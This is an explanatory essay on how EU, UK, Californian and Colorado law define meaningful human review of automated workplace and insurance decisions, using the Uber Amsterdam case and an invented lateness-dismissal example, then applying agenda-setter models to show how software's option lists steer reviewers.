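In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal judged a case involving an actual team of reviewers. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, such as a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then took the last step, under internal protocols that required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information.

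On paper, this was close to what the guidelines describe, and the court of first instance had accepted it as human involvement. The appeal court disagreed for drivers 1, 2 and 4. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The messages they received were general and did not describe what they had supposedly done. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków and that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to deactivate the account permanently. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

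Driver 3 lost on this point. The court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened, because Uber's message to the driver had described the conduct behind the deactivation and nobody disputed that Uber had held a personal interview beforehand.

The judgment is mainly about proof. The court found that a description of a procedure is poor evidence that anyone followed it in a particular case. It did not conclude that the Kraków staff lacked authority, that two people are too few, that a review has to last a certain time, or that every driver must have an interview. An interview is nevertheless practical evidence, because it leaves a witness outside the company and can bring out facts the software did not have. But a manager can hold a scripted interview with the dismissal letter already printed, so it would be unwise to treat an interview as sufficient in itself.

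The court ordered Uber to give the three drivers information about the automated decisions. In October 2023 Uber incurred a €584,000 penalty for failing to comply, according to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions.

When nobody reviews a decision, the dispute is over whether its effects are significant enough for Article 22 to apply. According to the law firm De Clercq, the Amsterdam District Court held that the effects of automatically matching drivers with passengers were not significant enough. The appeal court took a broader view and, in Biber's account, treated allocating rides, calculating prices and rating drivers as automated decisions. In a collective action against Uber, the foundation WIE International now alleges that the company breaches Article 22 both by setting drivers' pay automatically and by allocating rides automatically.

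The Dutch data protection authority has also fined Uber over automated suspensions and deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the authority found that a computer had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. Uber maintained that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

The same authority began consulting in March 2025 on practical guidance about meaningful human intervention. The guidance covers the reviewers, the design of the technology, the process around it and the organisation's governance, so it goes beyond whether the reviewer has authority. A reviewer with every formal power may still be unable to use it because of time pressure or an unclear interface, and the Dutch approach makes the firm responsible for those conditions.

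### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several EU digital laws, including the GDPR. One amendment would have rewritten Article 22 to state when solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also have clarified that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a worker can argue that automating her dismissal is not necessary because her manager could decide. The amendment would have greatly weakened that argument, and so reduced the firm's reason to involve the manager.

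The amendment has to pass both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) set out revisions for a meeting on 27 February. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that campaigned against the change, reports that a draft of the first compromise no longer contained the proposal to weaken Article 22. The Council's presidency prepared a second compromise text for a meeting on 24 April. These texts are negotiating drafts, and the existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a change.

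### The United Kingdom's new threshold

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Firms may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

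Article 22A also defines the threshold. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interprets this in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. It expects the person involved to:

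- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Neither designing the system nor entering the data counts as involvement, and the design happens long before there is a particular person to decide about. The ICO also wants firms to record how the reviewer was involved and to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which a reviewer may find hard to explain or challenge.

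One of the ICO's examples closely resembles the invented lateness case. An employer's clocking-in system flags that someone has been late a set number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful human involvement. The example is reassuring for employers, but it omits much of the practical difficulty. Its system flags a fact, while the one in the invented case proposes sanctions and lists dismissal first. The ICO also does not say how long the manager spent on the review or whether she asked the employee for an explanation. Given the five criteria in the same guidance, a glance at the attendance record is not necessarily enough.

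A firm might instead claim that its software never decided anything. The ICO accepts that a system is not making its own decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop takes. Opening a file after five late arrivals could be such a rule, but ranking three sanctions by their similarity to past cases is not, because it involves evaluating the worker's data.

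Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* explains that the ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026, with final guidance to follow. The wording may therefore change. Chambers, a publisher of law firm guides, says employers can either admit that a process is automated and apply the safeguards, or redesign it so that human involvement is meaningful. Since the first option is now usually lawful, British firms have less reason to pretend that a person reviews the decisions. They still have some reason to do so, because the safeguards cost money and sensitive data are subject to tighter rules.

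In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO had also looked at automated recruitment with 30 employers, and Mondaq reports that it found considerable benefits, particularly in the early stages of hiring, but also a need for more consistent human involvement, more transparency and better monitoring for bias. We can infer little from this about how often reviewers merely sign off on decisions, but it does suggest that employers had not agreed on what the reviewer's role involves.

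### California's three requirements

California puts the threshold in the definition of the technology. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations cover "automated decisionmaking technology", meaning technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. For the involvement to count, the human decision-maker must do or have three things:

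1. **Understanding:** know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision.
2. **Analysis:** review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
3. **Authority:** have the power to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If any of them is missing and the decision is significant, the business must give notice before using the technology, explain on request how it used the technology, and in many cases let people opt out. It can sometimes avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include hiring, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. A final warning is not on that list, so the regulations may cover only one of the outcomes on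 the same three cards.

An earlier draft of the regulations also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision, such as a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. That would have brought California close to SCHUFA. The agency removed this part before adopting them, so a Californian manager may rely heavily on a ranking as long as she really analyses it and the other relevant information.

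### The tests applied to the late worker

The tests overlap a good deal, although none of them sets a minimum time for a review.

| Test | EU guidelines and rulings | UK, ICO draft | California | In the lateness case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Able to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | Authority to make or change it | The manager can reject dismissal without asking permission |
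| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Trained in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output | She knows the order reflects past cases and isn't a measure of fairness |
| Information | Relevant data, including factors beyond the recommendation | Relevant data and factors | The output and any other relevant information | She sees the attendance log and any explanation the worker has given |
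| Time | No minimum, but the Dutch guidance addresses working conditions | Review must come before the decision takes effect | No minimum | She can open the log and make enquiries before the letter goes out |
| Actual assessment | More than a symbolic act, with evidence from the case | Applied to every decision, with a record | Must review and analyse | She notes what she checked and why she chose that card |

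If the manager clicks "dismissal" after two seconds, she does not count as really involved under the rules in any of the three places, however much authority she has. She also doesn't count if company policy obliges her to accept the top card, even if she spends a morning reading the file, because she cannot act on what she finds.

A more ordinary manager spends five minutes on the attendance log, understands the ranking, is free to reject it, and dismisses the worker without speaking to her. Under the British draft, the manager's review has a fair chance of counting as real human involvement. In California, the result depends on whether the worker's explanation was relevant information that the manager should have obtained, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't be in a dismissal. In the EU, the firm would have better evidence than Uber had if the manager wrote down her reasons, but its case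 would still be weakened, as Uber's was, because nobody heard from the worker.

Suppose she telephones the worker, learns that the bus timetable has changed, and writes in a later shift. She passes every test in the table, but her colleagues take the top card in 98 files out of 100. Under the ICO's approach, each of their decisions needs its own assessment, and her involvement in one decision doesn't count towards theirs. Under SCHUFA, a court might look at the pattern across all the files and treat the ranking itself as the decision. Article 22 would then apply to the firm's software even though one manager uses it well.

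## Rules that order a person to decide or review

Data protection law often lets a firm do without a human reviewer. Some newer laws require human involvement, but at different stages. California will require a person to corroborate certain dismissals before they happen. Colorado will let people ask for a human review after a decision goes against them. The EU AI Act requires companies to build certain systems so that people can oversee them, but this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone will review a particular case.

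### Corroboration before dismissal

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers software that uses statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the software assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The act would cover the lateness software but not a database that only stored the clock-in times.

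The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, sets four main rules for discipline and dismissal:

1. The employer may not rely solely on the system.
2. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision.
3. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision.
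4. An employer that did rely primarily on the output must tell the employee so in writing when it announces the decision. The notice must state that a person corroborated the output and name someone to contact. The employee can also ask for a description of her own data that the system used.

The reviewer may corroborate the decision with supervisors' evaluations, the personnel file, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses, but she may also use the "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS stands for automated decision system). In the lateness case, the manager could open the clock-in log, find the five late arrivals that the software counted, and stop there. This would catch a counting error but not a faulty clock, because the log and the output depend on the same clock.

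Some press accounts describe the law as stricter than it is. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reports that the reviewer must provide their own evidence, which the final text does not require. An earlier version came closer to requiring this, and a California Legislature bill analysis describes its duty to have the reviewer "conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information.

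It is also unclear what the reviewer has to corroborate. This hardly matters when the software only flags a fact. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which AI reviews timecards and identifies an employee as chronically absent, but the reviewer learns from the file that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the output. The lateness software also recommends dismissal. The manager can use the log to confirm that the worker was late, but not that dismissal is the right response. The act's definition of output includes recommendations, so there is a good argument that the manager also needs some support for the sanction, such as how the firm treated similar cases. But a court could accept the log alone.

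Most of these duties depend on the word "primarily", which the act does not define. A firm could claim that its managers only consult the software, and that it therefore owes the worker neither corroboration nor a notice. If the case reached a court or the state's Labor Commissioner, the firm would have to prove this once someone showed that it had used such a system to make the decision. But a worker who never received a notice may not know that the firm used software at all.

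The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check takes a manager half an hour and costs the firm $30, then counting only the penalty, the firm saves money by skipping it unless the chance of being fined for doing so is more than 6%. Punitive damages and legal fees would change that calculation if a case went to court. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks successive versions of the bill, records that legislators removed a provision letting workers sue for damages.

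### What changed after the 2025 veto

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that he agreed unregulated use of the technology could harm workers, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. He also thought the state should first see how well its new privacy regulations worked. He signed SB 947 three months before businesses had to comply with the regulations on automated decisions, so there was still little evidence of how well they worked.

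SB 7, in the version that reached Newsom (LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025)), would have required employers to:

- notify workers at least 30 days before first using a system for employment decisions, and keep a list of all the systems in use;
- tell job applicants if a system would help decide on their applications;
- avoid using customer ratings as the only or primary data for employment decisions;
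- give workers, on request, a copy of the last 12 months of their data behind a disciplinary decision.

SB 947 contains none of these duties. It also covers only employees, whereas SB 7 covered independent contractors and the deactivation of their accounts as well. SB 947 would therefore not protect a Californian driver in the position of the Uber drivers in the Amsterdam case if the law treats her as a contractor.

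The changes to the review itself did not all favour employers. SB 7 required the reviewer to compile and consider other relevant information, "if any", so rereading the system's own data would not have been enough where more existed. But it did not forbid employers to use an output that the reviewer had failed to support. SB 947 does, although this helps a worker only if the reviewer finds a problem, and the act lets the reviewer consult fewer sources than SB 7 did.

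### Denials that only a clinician may make

Some health insurance laws also specify the decision-maker's profession. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has applied since January 2025 to decisions about medical necessity, meaning whether a patient needs the treatment that the insurer would pay for. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

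SB 1120 also regulates the software. It must not base its output solely on data about groups of patients or replace a clinician's decision, and regulators must be able to inspect it. The separate rule on denials still allows insurers to automate approvals, and some insurers told the NAIC that they divide the work this way.

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. This covers a nurse's summary as well as a computer's recommendation, so an insurer can't avoid the rule by having a junior employee restate the software's output.

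These laws require more than SB 947 does, because the reviewer must make a clinical judgement and could lose their licence. But neither sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per clinician. "Solely" is also a weak limit. A medical director who reads the recommendation and one page of the patient's record has relied on two sources, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the record made no difference.

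California extended the principle from insurers to care providers with AB 1979, on the same day Newsom signed SB 947. The new law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### Review on request

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces a 2024 law that never came into operation. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a company must tell people when they are dealing with covered software and explain the software's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome. People can then have incorrect data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but the Act does not require a person to make the first decision.

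The act defines this review by describing the reviewer. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* lists the elements. The reviewer must have training and:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it.

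The addition of "primary evidence" is useful because it presumably requires a reviewer in the lateness case to look at the attendance records and whatever the worker has submitted, not just the software's one-line reason. The ban on defaulting to the output is harder to apply, because frequent agreement with the software does not prove deference.

Participants raised a similar question at the 26 October 2026 public hearing on the implementing rules. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) describes uncertainty over whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome. The second test would be easier to apply, but would give reviewers a reason to reverse good decisions.

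#### When the right applies

The right exists only if the software "materially influenced" the decision. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* quotes the statutory test, which requires the output to be more than a trivial factor in the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". The lateness software constrains the choice by cutting six options to three, and ranks the options by putting dismissal on top.

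A 6 October draft of the rules would have made material influence easier to establish by presuming it whenever a decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* explains that the presumption would apply to a tool that scores candidates for promotion even if the manager also interviewed everyone and read their files. The attorney general's office had earlier considered an option that would have let an employer rebut the presumption by showing that the manager recorded her own judgement before seeing the output, as in the human-first workflow.

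In Colorado, the law can still cover a decision that a manager has worked hard on, and the worker can still ask for another review. A firm therefore has much less to gain from adding a token reviewer than it does under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Under the act, the effect on the person must be significant, so it is doubtful whether a final warning would count. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* notes that the state's Department of Law considers state and local governments exempt, although the act covers essential government services. On that view, someone whose county refuses her a benefit has no right to a review under the act.

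#### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

A company has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". At worst, a firm that had automated its decisions and dismissed the people who used to make them could argue that it had nobody qualified to do the review.

Colorado's Department of Law adopted its implementing rules on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, the factors that bear on whether a company can refuse a review include the potential harm to the person, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses on this basis must support its refusal with specific evidence, which makes a blanket refusal risky. An employer would probably find it hard to refuse a dismissed worker, because losing a job is a serious harm.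 Companies that make many small decisions have a better argument for refusing.

#### Rules without an enforcer for now

As of 27 November, the rules still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general and publication, after which they would become final in 20 days, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

A federal court order also restricts enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the Trump administration joined the lawsuit. According to Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026), a magistrate judge approved a delay on 27 April 2026 that both xAI and Colorado's attorney general had requested. The delay carried over to the replacement act. According to Moore & Van Allen, xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask the court to block the act, and the attorney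 general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. xAI may decide not to make the request.

The act can therefore take effect on 1 January, but the attorney general, its only enforcer, has to wait to enforce it. Even without the order, until 2030 he must give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix any violation it can fix. The act creates no new right for individuals to sue, so a worker whose firm ignored her request for a review could complain to the attorney general but could not sue the firm under the act.

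### Systems that people can oversee

The EU AI Act puts duties on both the company that develops a system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). The strictest duties discussed here apply to high-risk systems. These include software intended for decisions about dismissal or promotion, or for monitoring and evaluating workers, so the lateness software would almost certainly be high-risk.

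Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly;
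- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The list describes what the overseer must be *able* to do, so a provider can comply by supplying clear instructions, an explanation of each ranking and a working override button, even if no manager ever uses them. The provision on automation bias sensibly focuses on systems that recommend decisions to people, but it concerns awareness, and a provider might likewise claim that a sentence in the manual is enough. A stop button alone gives the overseer only what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring.

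Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each of them independently missed one false match in five, both would miss only one in 25. But two people looking at the same blurred image and confidence score are unlikely to err independently, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

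The two-person rule also requires little and has a large exception. According to the act's preamble, automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough, and one of the two people may be the system's operator. EU or national law can lift the requirement if it would be disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, fields in which a mistaken match could be especially harmful.

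#### The deployer's duties

Under Article 26, a firm that has bought the system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the firm has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

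The requirement to give the overseer "support" is the closest Article 26 comes to requiring that she have enough time. A manager who must clear 200 files in a day has authority and perhaps training, but the firm would struggle to argue that it has given her the necessary support. However, the article does not set a caseload and leaves the firm free to organise its own staff.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 generally requires a person to approve each decision. A firm could let the lateness software send dismissal letters while a trained manager watched and could intervene (a "human on the loop"), and still argue that it complied with both articles. Article 22 of the GDPR would separately restrict those dismissals.

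These duties were due to apply to the lateness software and most other high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Earlier in 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as lifts. A system on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Employers who buy software before December 2027 and don't significantly change its design may therefore avoid Article 26 for years.

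### The late worker under each law

| | California, SB 947 | Colorado, SB 26-189 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal letter | Someone corroborates the decision, if the firm relied primarily on the software | Nobody has to look at the case | A trained person must be able to intervene, but need not look at the case |
| After the letter | The worker receives a notice and can ask about her data | She receives an explanation and can ask for a review | She can ask the firm to explain the software's role |
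| A final warning instead | The same duties apply | Possibly not covered | The same oversight duties apply |
| The least the firm might do | Compare the software's count with the clock-in log | Have a trained colleague reread the file and confirm the dismissal | Train a manager, provide an override button and keep the logs |

Suppose again that the worker was late because her bus timetable had changed. In California, the manager may never learn this, because she doesn't have to interview anyone and the log has no information about buses. If the manager finds out, she can treat the software's output as incomplete, and the firm may not use it.

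In Colorado, the worker can put the timetable in her request, and a reviewer who has to consider the relevant primary evidence can't easily ignore it. The later review may be better informed than the earlier one, but by then she has lost her job. The firm has 30 days to send the explanation. Duane Morris' *Colorado's Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* reports that the August draft of the rules allowed another 45 days for the review. She could wait 75 days, plus the time she took to write the request, and a worker who has found another job by then may not bother.

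Under the AI Act, much depends on the provider's instructions. If they require employers to ask for an explanation before considering a sanction, an employer that skips this step breaches Article 26. If they don't include this step, the manager can still override the recommendation but may have no reason to do so.

### What a reviewer costs

Employers have objected mainly to the cost and the timetable. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. He asks that the duties begin at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this statement does not bind the attorney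 general. The American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) argues that lenders could not build a human review function in a matter of weeks. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, warned that requests about routine matters would overwhelm compliance staff. In California, hospital employers opposed SB 947 through a coalition (California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*).

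Unions and their allies cite harm to workers. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* reports that the office of Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote SB 947, pointed to people whom employers had fired by mistake because of workplace monitoring software. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said the law would help stop some of the worst abuses of AI at work.

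The amount of work depends a good deal on when the review happens. Suppose 300 of the firm's 2,000 lateness files a year end in a warning or dismissal, and a careful review takes half an hour. Reviewing all 300 beforehand would take 150 hours, but if only 30 workers asked for a review afterwards, it would take 15. The firm would still have to train reviewers and keep records, so the lenders' objection about building a review function has some force even when few people use it. CCIA's fear of too many requests is harder to assess before the right exists, and firms could reduce the number by making fewer bad decisions.

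Neither side, as reported, gives figures that would settle the matter. Crenshaw's request for a cost study is reasonable, but the study he wants, of costs to businesses, would leave out the wages lost by people whom a careful reviewer would have kept in their jobs.

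## How the option set shapes the choice

Most of the laws described so far address whether the reviewer understands the software's output, checks it and can reject it. A manager can do all of this carefully and still reach a decision she wouldn't have made alone, because the options didn't include the outcome she would have preferred.

*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), an introductory guide, defines agenda-setting power as the power to limit other people's possibilities to those the power holder finds acceptable, tolerable or desirable. On this account, people already exercise it when they decide whether to build a model. In the lateness case, the personnel officer exercised it by making five late arrivals a disciplinary matter.

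The software can then steer the manager before she chooses. It can omit an option, as the filter did with the later shift, or rank one option above the others. It can describe the same facts as "repeated failure to attend on time" on one card and "a few minutes late on five mornings" on another. It can also pad the list. If it added a demotion, a transfer to another city and a month's unpaid suspension, none of which the manager would consider, she would have six cards but no more real choice than before. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a choice can be illusory even when options are abundant. Ji is writing about major decisions in a person's own life, such as choosing a career, but the point also applies to a padded list at work.

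### Options the reviewer never sees

In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes the omission of options from the better-known automation bias. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets but gives the alternatives too little weight and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. In the triage trap, the system filters out the alternatives and shows a single "best" target, which the commander can approve or refuse but can't compare with others.

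Both failures could occur in the lateness case. The manager might see a card for the later shift and pass over it because dismissal is ranked first, or the system might not offer that card. Training her to be more sceptical of the ranking would help only if the card is there.

Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer. A firm could similarly require its software to list each option it removed and the reason. Talbert also suggests hiding the system's confidence score until an analyst has recorded a judgement, and requiring a one-sentence rationale before a strike. These last two measures mainly improve the choice among visible options, and Talbert concedes that they cannot fully prevent the triage trap without a rule on what the system must show.

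The essay's evidence is mostly anecdotal. In one training exercise, Talbert's team played the enemy and used AI to monitor a hotel's cameras. A member of the opposing team left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered, and the system moved that camera's feed down its list. An analyst rewound the footage only after another sensor suggested that the man had gone, and then recognised his walk. Talbert offers this only as an illustration. The episode also suggests that ranking and omission are less distinct than the essay implies, because the feed was available throughout but nobody had a reason to look at it until the other sensor reacted.

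### The agenda-setter model

Political economists have studied a similar problem in referendums on public spending. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled an agenda setter, a body such as a school board that alone may propose a budget. They assumed that it wants to spend as much as possible. Voters can only accept the proposal or reject it and get a fallback that the law has fixed in advance.

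Suppose every voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If the schools get $8 million when voters reject the board's proposal, the board can get $12 million approved, because voters find the two sums equally bad (the model counts indifference as a yes). If the schools get nothing after a rejection, the board can get $20 million approved. The worse the fallback, the further the board can move the result from what voters want, even though they vote freely and nobody lies to them.

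In the late worker example, the possible outcomes form a scale of severity, with no action at 0, a later shift at 3, a final warning at 5 and dismissal at 10. The manager's ideal is 3, and she picks the listed option closest to it.

| Options on the list | Distance of each from 3 | Her pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | 3, 2, 7 | 5, the final warning |
| 0, 5, 8, 10 | 3, 2, 5, 7 | 5, the final warning |
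| 0, 10 | 3, 7 | 0, no action |
| 0, 3, 5, 10 | 3, 0, 2, 7 | 3, the later shift |

With the original three cards, she freely chooses a final warning, which is two points harsher than she wanted. Adding an option at 8, perhaps a long suspension, doesn't change her choice. A new option changes her choice only if it lies between 1 and 5. An option at 4 would bring her closer to the outcome she wanted, but she can get that outcome only if the missing later shift is added or she has the right to write it in.

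The firm's records would make this look like independent judgement. The manager rejected dismissal, the software's top-ranked option, so her choice raises the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. A firm could correctly cite a high override rate to show that its managers don't defer to the ranking, but the rate would not show that every manager who wanted a later shift settled for a warning.

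The firm can also change the manager's decision without changing the software, by making the fallback less attractive. If the list contains only no action and the suspension at 8, she would normally choose no action, which is three points from her ideal, while the suspension is five points away. But if the firm marks managers down for closing files without a sanction, and she minds this as much as three more points of distance, no action becomes equivalent to an option six points away, and she chooses the suspension.

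In *The Setter Model*, Howard Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. The 1978 version assumes a single vote and a setter who knows exactly what the voters want. The severity scale is similarly crude, because it treats a later shift as simply a mild punishment when the shift also removes the cause of the lateness.

The example also assumes that the manager knew her ideal before she saw the cards. She may instead form her view from the cards, and a final warning would then look like the sensible middle course. Cheng and Houben (2026) argue in *Who's Sense is This?* that when an AI presents its insights while people's understanding is still vague, it may dilute or exclude their own perspectives. They do not test this with an experiment. If they are right, the model understates the problem, because the manager may never discover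 that she would have preferred a later shift.

Letting the setter propose repeatedly can increase her power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the results of earlier votes. In many settings she gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, even though the voters look ahead and she cannot make binding promises. This is some reason for caution about the long exchanges between person and software that Chiodo and colleagues favour, at least when a disciplinary panel decides by majority vote. A lone manager is safer because she can refuse every proposal and keep the fallback.

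### Nobody has to intend it

The setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model wants a particular outcome, though not necessarily for selfish reasons. Their example is a school superintendent who sincerely believes that the community needs better schools. The personnel software can produce the same effect even though it has no goal of its own. It dropped the later shift because nobody had written a letter template for it. Ranking options by similarity to past decisions also makes an option the firm has never tried unlikely to come first.

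A language model's ranking can depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which the options are listed. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested AI agents choosing between products on a shopping site. Being listed first raised a product's chances of being chosen by 90 percentage points with GPT-4.1 Nano and lowered them by about 35 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even when the products were matched on features such as price, order still significantly affected the choices of 13 of the 17 models, usually in favour of the second product. Among human participants, the effect of order was 4 points and not statistically significant. Both named models are small and now dated, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. But if personnel software used a model like these to rank sanctions, the order in which the staff handbook lists them might decide which one it ranks first.

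A few words of instruction can also change how varied the software's options are. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf and propose statements to a group. Telling each representative to start from the viewpoint of the person it represents and avoid bland common ground made the pool of proposals two to three times as diverse as it was under the system's usual prompt. Whoever wrote the usual prompt may not have intended to narrow the pool.

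### Putting the missing option back

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) suggests how much a missing option can matter. People faced moral dilemmas with four possible answers, including a compromise and an alternative that reframed the problem. About 60% chose one of those two, whether people had written them (60.4%) or GPT-5 had (62.2%). All of these participants would have had to settle for something else if they had been offered only the two sides of the dilemma. The similar percentages do not prove that GPT-5 writes equally good alternatives, because the human-written and AI-written ones were for different dilemmas.

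When fifteen language models answered the same kind of question, they chose a compromise or reframed alternative 41% of the time on average if people had written it and 82% if GPT-5 had. The same caution applies, but the gap is large. If a manager types in "later shift" and the software ranks her suggestion against its own, hers may be at a disadvantage.

Like the write-in box, the open rule in legislatures lets members propose alternatives to a committee's bill. The value of such a right depends on how easy it is to use. Romer and Rosenthal trace the setter's power to "barriers to entry" in formulating alternatives. If choosing a card takes one click but writing in an option requires a new letter, a business case and a director's approval, most managers will choose a card. Talbert makes the same complaint about screens where an analyst needs five clicks to question a target but only one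 to approve it.

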